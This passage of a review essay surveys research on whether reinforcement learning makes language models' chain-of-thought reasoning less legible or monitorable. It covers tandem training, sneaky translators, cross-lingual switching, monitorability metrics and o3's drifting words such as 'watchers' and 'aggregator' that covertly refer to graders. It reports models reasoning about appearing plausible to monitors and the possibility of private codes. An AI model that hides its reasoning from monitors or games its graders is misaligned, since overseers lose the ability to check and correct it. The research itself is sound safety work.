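Shao and colleagues also found a legibility problem in the verifier's writing. The verifier was rewarded for giving the right grade, so it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still receive the full reward. They trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. When they added this model's scores to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy.

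### Writing alongside a weaker model

Another approach is to make the stronger model share the writing with a weaker one. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a "senior" model that took turns with a weaker "junior" model, which stayed fixed. The two produced one solution and received one reward. The senior soon used less jargon and remained more accurate than the junior. The researchers warn that training both models at once might require extra constraints to stop them from developing a private code, as often happens when a speaker and a listener learn together.

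*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to competition maths. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before reinforcement learning, and a coin flip after each word decided which model wrote the next. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right, first with the senior alone and then with the two models writing alternate steps. The last column shows how poorly the junior predicted the senior's reasoning, per token, so lower means more predictable.

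| Training | Senior alone | With junior | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| Correct answers only, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

The weaker KL penalty made almost no difference, in line with the correctness-only run of Kirchner and colleagues. The stronger penalty kept the reasoning predictable but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Tandem training lowered accuracy by less than one point, well within the margin of error, and the senior lost almost no accuracy when it had to share the work.

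Stopping training early also made the reasoning as predictable as the strong KL penalty did, and it reduced accuracy less. The study by Kirchner and colleagues lacks this comparison, which shows that some of the apparent benefit of a legibility pressure can come from the model having learned less. Tandem training still produced higher accuracy than stopping early, both when the model worked alone and when it worked with the junior.

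It is less clear what the results mean for human readers. Jiao and colleagues measured how well the junior could predict and continue the text, but did not test people. The junior learned largely from human writing, so text it can predict is probably closer to ordinary usage. But the two models can also succeed together because the junior corrects the senior's mistakes or solves part of the problem itself, without following the senior's reasoning.

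### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn its notes into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for correctness alone, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In the sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. They ran eight rounds of training, resetting the translator and verifier before each round as in the original game.

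| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy, so the legibility tax nearly disappeared on this measure. But the prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. The translator could therefore preserve accuracy by copying the answer, even if its steps were poor.

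The 22.3% figure probably makes the tax in the ordinary game look larger than it is. That prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the difference. Their reward, training method and models also differed from those of Kirchner and colleagues, and they stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer become convincing enough.

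Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. They observe that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that a shorter solution can omit a step the reader needs. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent over two days, if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 42 × 3 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. A reader would have to supply the missing addition to see which answer was right, and the wrong answer seems to follow more naturally from the steps shown.

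The reward may even encourage convincing arguments for the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of its total. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses some reward if it convinces the verifier more than the average attempt. But a translation that convinces the verifier less than average loses 2 points, which is more than a convincing one can lose with four attempts per problem. The translator therefore does best by being slightly more convincing than average about a wrong answer. A perfectly sound verifier would not accept such a translation, but the verifiers in these experiments are not perfect.

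Even a flawless translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, a much weaker standard than matching the solver's reasoning. Someone investigating the solver's behaviour would have to read its original notes, and the solver's training does not reward keeping those notes readable.

Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tested what happens when the verifier is removed after training. The correctness-only prover began from the same starting model as the helpful prover, so its decline shows what happens to a model that never had a verifier. With a separate translator, developers could continue to train the solver for correctness while keeping the translator's weights fixed, but the solver's notes might become less and less like those the translator was trained on.

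## Does reinforcement learning make written reasoning less readable?

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, and it eventually wrote solutions that people could hardly follow. Other groups have since published details of similar training runs on reasoning models and compared the models' writing before and after training. Some found that it had become less readable, and others that it had become more informative.

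### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a pretrained base model that had seen no supervised examples of how to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of markers and an answer between another. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for using the markers, regardless of what it wrote in the reasoning section.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought became much longer. They also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing arose because the base model was trained mostly on English and Chinese text. It gives no figures for readability or mixing in this run, so the only evidence that legibility declined is its description.

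R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.001, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. A KL penalty with a moving reference mainly limits how fast the language changes rather than how far it can go. If the first 400 steps reached the optimum, the model's probabilities would be proportional to π₀ × exp(R/β), where π₀ is the original reference model's distribution and R is the reward. With that model as the new reference, the next optimum would be proportional to π₀ × exp(2R/β), and after n periods the exponent would be nR/β. Resetting the reference would therefore have the same effect as dividing β by the number of periods, which was 26 in this run. Real training would not reach the optimum in 400 steps, so the effect was probably smaller.

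For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning it then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the model answers an English question with a 1,000-word chain of thought and 900 of those words are English, it receives 0.9 on top of its other rewards.

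After the fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek blames the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. On a Chinese high-school olympiad, though, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. The two models' training differed in too many ways to say how much of that gap came from making the text readable.

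The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a separate test of the language reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned by imitating R1's outputs. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward but gradually fell over about 5,000 steps without it. Accuracy on maths was about the same either way, while accuracy on coding was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek plots these results without stating the final values. The axis for language consistency runs only from 0.86 to 1, so even the model without the reward seems to have kept at least 86% of its words in the target language. The axis for coding accuracy spans 12 percentage points, so the loss in coding accuracy was at most that large.

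### Switching to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a much larger shift. The researchers translated a standard set of grade-school maths problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained three small models on each translation, rewarding correct answers, and measured the share of words in the models' reasoning that were in the question's language. The table shows six of the fifteen combinations of model and language.

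| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama (3B), Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama (3B), Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama (3B), Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen (1.5B), Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen (1.5B), Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
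| OLMo (1B), Chinese | 25.5% | 59.8% | 75.8% | 0.3% |

In seven of the fifteen combinations the model switched mostly to English, a change the paper calls cross-lingual collapse. In the other eight, at least 82% of the words stayed in the language of the question. Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 points in the combinations that switched, compared with 1 to 16 points in the rest. This gap partly reflects low starting scores, because OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, switched in all five languages and had the most room to improve.

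The pattern fits selection, in which training makes English more likely because the model's attempts in English are right more often. In the Ukrainian run with Llama, the switch to English and a sharp rise in accuracy both happened between about steps 100 and 250. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8, which made the model's attempts less varied, it kept 81% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 65.6% accuracy. The model probably made fewer attempts in English at the lower temperature, so training had less English to reinforce.

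Training on harder problems made Qwen more likely to switch languages. After 2,000 training steps on the grade-school problems in Korean, it still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 47.5% on the grade-school test and from 27% to 47% on a harder one.

Preventing the switch reduced the benefit of training. The researchers gave the Ukrainian model a bonus of 0.5 times the share of its words that were Ukrainian. It then wrote 82% of its words in Ukrainian and scored 62.5%, keeping about half of the 17-point gain. Discarding attempts written mostly in English worked slightly better, with 88% Ukrainian words and 63.8% accuracy. The loss of accuracy was larger than DeepSeek's on maths, probably because DeepSeek's model was already working in a language it handled well.

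Whether legibility declined in these runs depends on the reader. A Ukrainian student who asks for help in Ukrainian may be unable to follow the English reasoning, while an English-speaking researcher can read it more easily than before. The models moved towards the human language they knew best, not a private code. Bigger models can also switch to English, and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo did so from both languages tested. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, kept more than 90% of its words in the language of the question.

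### Does mixing languages help?

If models reason better when they mix languages, reinforcement learning will favour mixing, and a language-consistency reward will reduce accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that mixing is often useful. They found that mixing increased across checkpoints from one small training run as reinforcement learning went on. Attempts that mixed languages also succeeded more often than other attempts at the same problem.

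Li and colleagues then tested a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese maths problems. When they blocked it from using English words, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, perhaps partly because it had not been trained to write that way. But on fill-in-the-blank maths questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. They suggest that the model was better at this kind of problem in Chinese and switched to English out of habit. They also trained a small classifier to predict when switching languages would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

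However, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, cite work by Xie and colleagues in which answers to logic puzzles were more accurate when they did not mix languages. Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, so mixed answers could be less accurate overall even if mixing helped on each individual problem.

Wang and colleagues also restricted which scripts models could use in their reasoning. On logic puzzles in Hindi, allowing only Latin letters raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters also helped with Arabic and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting models to the puzzle's own script made little difference, and forcing them into another script lowered accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters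 was no better than allowing only one of them. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the model's stronger language rather than from mixing languages.

A few switches may instead be useful because the other language has a shorter, less ambiguous term. Li and colleagues point out that the English word "undefined" takes one token, while two common Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. A bilingual reader could easily follow such a switch. In harder cases, the model changed language entirely after getting stuck and often still failed.

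Even the comparison between R1-Zero and R1 depends on how researchers measure language mixing. On Chinese maths problems, Li and colleagues found at least one language switch in 10.9% of R1-Zero's answers and 27.1% of R1's, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. But a larger share of R1-Zero's tokens were in the other language (0.82%, against 0.38%). Li and colleagues also generated the answers by always taking the most likely next token. DeepSeek warns in its supplement that this method makes long reasoning more repetitive and gives results that vary a lot between checkpoints.

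### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether written reasoning is useful to the model and whether it is useful to a reader. Word counts can't show either of these, even when the reasoning is in the right language.

To measure causal importance, they cut off the model's reasoning after its first k tokens and make it answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability that it gives the answer it would have given after all T tokens, and let p_T be that probability with the reasoning complete. Then

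causal importance = average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over k = 1, 2, …, T

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability is 10% throughout the first half of the reasoning and 90% throughout the second. The divergence is about 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so causal importance is about 0.27. If the probability is already 90% before the model writes anything and stays there, causal importance is zero.

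A high score shows that the model needed to write something, but not that it needed those particular words.

Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning makes sense without the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. "Rotate the grid as instructed" would usually score 0, because nobody can follow it without the instructions. A list of the grid's rows after each rotation would probably score 1. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass even if it skips steps or argues clearly for a wrong answer.

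Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 tasks, including geometry, ciphers and small logic puzzles. Training rewarded only the outcome. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. The results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning. On a task about transforming grids of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on one type of logic puzzle wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a phrase from the prompt's formatting instructions. But each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally makes reasoning worse.

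This probably happened because the models didn't need to reason in writing on these tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that wrote reasoning. On the other tasks, writing the reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. Similarly, messages in signalling games can change freely when nobody relies on them.

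The opposite happened on a hard maths dataset, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The reasoning became longer and more detailed, although training did not reward length or detail.

### A few examples beforehand

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the reasoning in those solutions but not the answers. After that, they ran reinforcement learning as before, rewarding only the outcome. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

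| Example solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures also kept rising during reinforcement learning, after the supervised training had ended. But in Lu and colleagues' translation game, English deteriorated as soon as the training that protected it stopped. One difference is that the Qwen model's written steps seem to have helped it solve the problems, so the outcome reward would have reinforced them. The training on each task was also short, at about 160,000 attempts (eight on each of 20,000 problems), compared with more than five million for R1-Zero.

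The researchers also tried rewarding the two measures directly, without example solutions, by adding either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the outcome reward. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, but its vocabulary became narrower.

A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. To check, Yu and colleagues removed any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning and scored what was left. The improvement remained, so copying doesn't explain all of it. The added rewards carry no information about how to solve the problem, so they did not reliably help on tasks where the original model almost never succeeded.

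### The "free gift"

Some earlier studies reported that monitorability improves early in reinforcement learning, even though nothing rewards it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined this using two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on maths, code, science, instructions with explicit constraints, or a combination of these. The reward depended only on correct answers and the required format.

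To measure monitorability, they mostly added hints to test questions. A separate language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

If the monitor detects 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and correctly reports no influence in 75% of the others, the score is 0.6. A monitor that always reports an influence scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average.

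The table shows how the score changed, averaged over the two models and three areas of testing.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the table probably overstates how much. Its first column uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, which may have scored well partly by chance, and its second column measures later progress from that peak. But training the larger model on science made it less monitorable on code and on a test of whether models hide their abilities.

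Xiong and colleagues found that models usually became easier to monitor as their answers became less varied, perhaps because the models settled into a few consistent ways of reasoning. More monitorable models also attended more to the prompt while reasoning and answering, but they tended to attend less to their reasoning while answering. A model might therefore mention a hint in its reasoning but take it directly from the prompt when answering. A monitor would then correctly report the hint's influence even though the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning.

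To test for this, the researchers altered the conclusion of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the larger model, answers generally followed the altered text more closely at checkpoints with higher monitorability. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller model. I trust this test more than attention weights, which are only indirect evidence of what a model uses, but the test does not fully rule out the problem.

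### Reconciling the results

Before reinforcement learning, the models used by Xiong and colleagues had already learned from supervised examples of long reasoning, while the Qwen model used by Yu and colleagues had not. When Yu and colleagues supplied some examples, their measures also rose during reinforcement learning. Without examples, reasoning tended to score well at the end on the same tasks where it had scored well at the start. Outcome rewards may therefore preserve or strengthen useful reasoning that a model already produces, but often fail to create it.

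The tasks matter as well. Reasoning improved on the hard maths dataset, where the model probably could not have learned much without it, and declined on tasks that the model could learn to answer directly. But difficulty alone isn't enough to improve reasoning. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model only on maths problems it usually failed, its average monitorability ended at 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. They suggest that it succeeded too rarely to learn consistent habits. In the Korean experiment, the model did learn from harder problems, but it learned to reason in English.

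Different measures can also move in opposite directions within a single run. A model that switches from Ukrainian to English would score lower on a count of Ukrainian words, but its reasoning might be more informative to a monitor that reads English well. A chain of thought that mentions a hint could score well on monitorability but have no causal importance, if the model would have followed the hint without writing any reasoning.

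The effect of training stage is harder to assess because no study applied all these measures throughout one long run. Xiong and colleagues' runs lasted 800 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover that was rewarded only for correctness, and its maths solutions did not become unintelligible until late in training. These results are consistent with readability improving early and declining later, but the models, tasks and batch sizes differ too much to confirm that pattern.

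### What each experiment measured

| Experiment | Form | Meaning | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's language-reward test | Share of words in the target language | – | – |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Share of words in each language | – | – |
| Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Amount of mixing | – | Whether accuracy changes when they restrict the language or script |
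| Yu and colleagues | – | Sufficiency, in part | Causal importance |
| Xiong and colleagues | – | Whether the text reveals a hint's influence | Whether the answer follows an altered conclusion |

The clearest evidence of decline is in form, and much of it is switching from one human language to another. Reliance rose on some tasks and fell on others. Meaning is the least well tested. Sufficiency compares two readings by the same outside model, and doesn't check either against how the reasoning model used its words. If a model started writing "clockwise" for anticlockwise turns, GPT-4o-mini could misread the word both times and the reasoning would still score 1. The hint tests would also miss this change unless it affected how the model wrote about hints. None of these experiments tracked individual words the way Lee and colleagues did when they found "punk" in place of "child", so they don't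 show whether reinforcement learning causes semantic drift in written reasoning.

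## How unreadable is the reasoning of released models?

The reinforcement learning experiments compared a model's writing before and after a training run that the researchers controlled. People studying a released model see only the final version and don't know exactly what shaped its writing. Several released models have reportedly produced reasoning that looks like gibberish. Some of these reports held up when other people checked them, but one of the best known did not.

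### Fourteen models and one grader

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models. The main test of R1 used 100 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, with three attempts at each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Another language model, GPT-4o, then gave each chain of thought an illegibility score (higher means harder to read).

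R1-Zero had an average illegibility score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ-32B 3.78, while smaller models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. Anthropic's Claude models were notably easier to read. Jose describes the worst reasoning as a mixture of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, followed by a perfectly coherent final answer. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions, so it might be less useful to a person checking it when they most need help.

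Jose tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and making the model answer from the legible part alone. Accuracy fell by 53%, and Jose takes this as a sign that the illegible text contributes to performance. But the cut removed all the later reasoning, not just the illegible text. A model that has to answer halfway through a hard problem will often do worse, even if the rest of its reasoning would have been clear. A fairer test would also cut readable chains of thought at similar points and compare the drops in accuracy.

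In another test, Jose collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Across all the questions, legibility barely correlated with correctness. On some questions the more legible attempts were correct more often, and on others less often.

### The same model from another company

R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model and sell access to it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that sent the requests for the main R1 test to one of these companies, Targon. An independent researcher later reran Jose's code with R1 served by another company, Novita. Both companies appear to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision. The table compares the new results with figures recalculated from Jose's data. The recalculated average matches the paper's, but the shares of high scores differ from the paper's 70%, 45% and 29.4% for scores of at least 3, 5 and 7. The researcher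 could not explain the difference. The published and recalculated shares are both far higher than Novita's.

| R1 served by | Average illegibility | Score of 3 or more | Score of 5 or more | Score of 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targon | 4.3 | 79.3% | 34.9% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 33% | 0.5% | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

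No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5, and the gibberish common in the Targon data did not appear at all.

The answers suggest that something was wrong with Targon's version. Of the 60 Targon attempts that scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 gave a wrong answer, compared with about a third of the other attempts. Harder questions might explain some of that difference, so the researcher also compared Targon with Novita on the questions where Targon's three attempts averaged at least 7. Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Choosing the questions where Targon's text was worst biases this comparison against Targon, but Novita also did better on the full set. A fault in how a company runs a model could easily damage both its reasoning and its answers. Nobody can now confirm this against DeepSeek's own service, because it no longer offers R1.

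Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper did not have good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also accepted that each company's version should have gone through a capability test first, but argued more narrowly that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more. The researcher who did the rerun agreed with this narrower point. The new results suggest that the gibberish was worse than the clear reasoning R1 could have written, but they don't show that it was worse than writing nothing.

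The rerun also reverses the comparison between R1 and its smaller imitators. R1 scored higher than they did in the original data, but its new average of 2.3 is well below theirs. R1's original score was also close to R1-Zero's, more likely because the serving problem inflated it than because DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable achieved little. R1-Zero's score could be inflated too, but the model is harder to retest because it is no longer available through a public service. DeepSeek's own description of R1-Zero's poor readability doesn't depend on these scores.

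### What the grader counted as illegible

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes a second attempt to repeat the study. R1, again served by Novita, again produced no garbled text. Its least legible chain of thought, a long attempt at an organic chemistry problem, scored 5. The model repeatedly revised the arrangement of the atoms and eventually abandoned part of the question, but a chemist could follow what it wrote. The original data, by contrast, included phrases such as "not loser winkels include honey". GPT-4o gave the original texts much the same scores when it regraded them, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference.

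QwQ's results did replicate. Its new chains of thought scored about as badly as the old ones, and possibly worse. But when other language models graded the same texts with the same instructions, their scores differed considerably from GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o also seems to have penalized text that a person could understand. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and its chains of thought were much more likely to get a high illegibility score if they contained at least 100 Chinese characters. In a random sample of chains of thought with non-Latin characters, another model translated the foreign passages and judged almost all of them coherent in context. Chains of thought with frequent hesitation, such as "hmm" and "wait", also tended to get higher scores. Hesitant reasoning may be tiring to read, but a monitor can still tell what the model is doing. Repetition did not seem to raise the scores.

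These are only correlations, and a hard question might lead to more Chinese, hesitation and gibberish at once. Still, they weaken the case that QwQ relies on meaningless text. If GPT-4o marked a passage as illegible because it was in Chinese or because QwQ was correcting a mistake, cutting the reasoning there would remove useful work that a bilingual reader could follow.

Emmons and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by scoring legibility only when the model solves the problem. But this excludes the failures, where a reader may most want to know what went wrong. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* recommends using automated scores to find passages for people to read, rather than to infer why a model writes as it does.

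### o3's odd words

The strangest examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI gave the safety lab Apollo Research access to o3's chains of thought for a joint study of deceptive behaviour. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints several passages from that study. In one, a fairly clear sentence about tests turns into "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, the words "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" each appear more than ten times before the model writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back." and returns to the question.

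o3 uses these odd words regularly. The joint study compared its vocabulary with ordinary web text and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning. That could still be a small share of the text. At that ratio, a word that made up one in ten million words on the web would make up six in every thousand of o3's. The odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA questions than in the tests of deception, so they are not just a reaction to being tested for bad behaviour.

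1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can overlap. Three of them lead to fairly clear predictions.

- **A better language.** The words have acquired meanings that help o3 solve problems. Removing them should make its answers much worse.
- **Spandrels.** The words are accidental by-products that spread because they happened to appear in successful attempts. Removing them should make little or no difference.
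- **A fresh start.** The words carry no thought themselves, but they fill the recent text and help the model break out of a repetitive line of reasoning, as a walk might help a person.

The other three are deliberate concealment, gradual drift, and conflict between different tendencies that the model has learned.

The passage that ends with "Let's step back" fits the idea of a fresh start, although one passage can't rule out the other explanations. Meta described something close to the spandrel explanation while training its code model CWM. Gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded. Jose, commenting on the typology, favours a version of the spandrel explanation in which the words started as accidents but have become slightly useful, perhaps because they give the model extra computing steps. Deleting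 them would then lower performance a little. But performance could also drop because the model is used to seeing the words, so even a careful deletion test might not show whether they are useful. Outside researchers can't run that test on o3 because they can't edit its hidden reasoning.

The repetition also seems to have a different origin from the rest of o3's unusual language. According to a researcher who worked on the transcripts, the loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" came mostly from safety training, which followed the reinforcement learning that built o3's abilities. The safety training included supervised examples of reasoning, which one might have expected to make the text more readable. The earlier version of o3 looped much less, but it already used some ordinary words in new ways.

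### Words with new meanings

OpenAI examined this change in March 2026, using versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The researchers were studying how often the model reasoned about who might be grading or watching it, and noticed that it used unexpected words in this reasoning, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Across five test scenarios, these words were rare early in training. Later versions used them more, and more often to mean something outside the scenario, such as a hidden grader or a monitor.

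For example, suppose the model's task in a scenario is to keep a factory's safety records, and its chain of thought mentions what "the aggregator" will accept. A reader would probably take this to be software that combines the factory's data. If the word instead refers to whatever is scoring the model, the sentence is about getting a good grade. The reader would have no reason to check, because the sentence contains no strange words or bad grammar.

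This is the closest that evidence on released models comes to the semantic drift in Lee and colleagues' translation game, where "punk" replaced "child". Such drift can be hard to find. A comparison with web text easily picks out "illusions" and "overshadow", but OpenAI found the new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" only through extensive manual reading. An automated readability grader would probably score these sentences well.

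Some of the new meanings are easier to guess than others. Most readers would understand "watchers" in "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", because it is a natural word for people who might read one's notes. "Aggregator" is much harder to guess. The early figures must also rest on few examples, because the words were rare then. Only one training run was analysed in depth, so nobody can tell whether the new meanings increased reward or arose by chance.

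The name "Redwood" has broadened in a similar way, and often seems to mean little more than "this looks like a safety test". METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly said that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was testing it. OpenAI replies that this may not always be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. In OpenAI's five scenarios, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In the scenario where it was most frequent, "Redwood" appeared about once every 3,000 tokens.

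### Later OpenAI models

METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain words like "marinade" and "illusions". These models may share a base model with o3 or may have learned from its reasoning. If so, an odd vocabulary can pass from one model to the next, and these two models aren't separate cases of it arising.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a different change in GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Apollo Research measured how many of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script.

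| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

The share for GPT-5.3-Codex is more than 30 times that of either earlier model, but still only about one token in 180. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a reader with a translator would lose little. They were more common when the model had fallen into a repetitive loop, which suggests that at least some of them are a symptom of reasoning going wrong. The measure would miss a switch to French or Spanish, and it can't detect an English word used with a changed meaning.

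OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the model's lower monitorability to shorter or almost empty chains of thought. However, it also calls the wording in one test "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

Some reasoning is hard to read because it is clipped. In an analysis published in April 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 worked on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its chains of thought began in more or less complete sentences. Later on, it used "to be" less often, left out spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. It occasionally added a Chinese word, such as the one for "at least". DeepSeek penalized long reasoning when it trained this model, so the clipped style could be the start of a more compact private language.

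If so, the new forms should take up fewer tokens, but many of them don't:

| Full word | Tokens | Model's abbreviation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens. When the analyst spelled out the shortened words and changed nothing else, the passage took 89.

According to the analysis, the model is imitating the notes of people who are thinking quickly. People write "Dg" to save keystrokes, but the abbreviation saves a language model nothing. The best evidence for imitation is that a model wrote the Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with the wrong final character, one that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by entering the sound of each word and choosing from a list. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably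 learned the error from human text.

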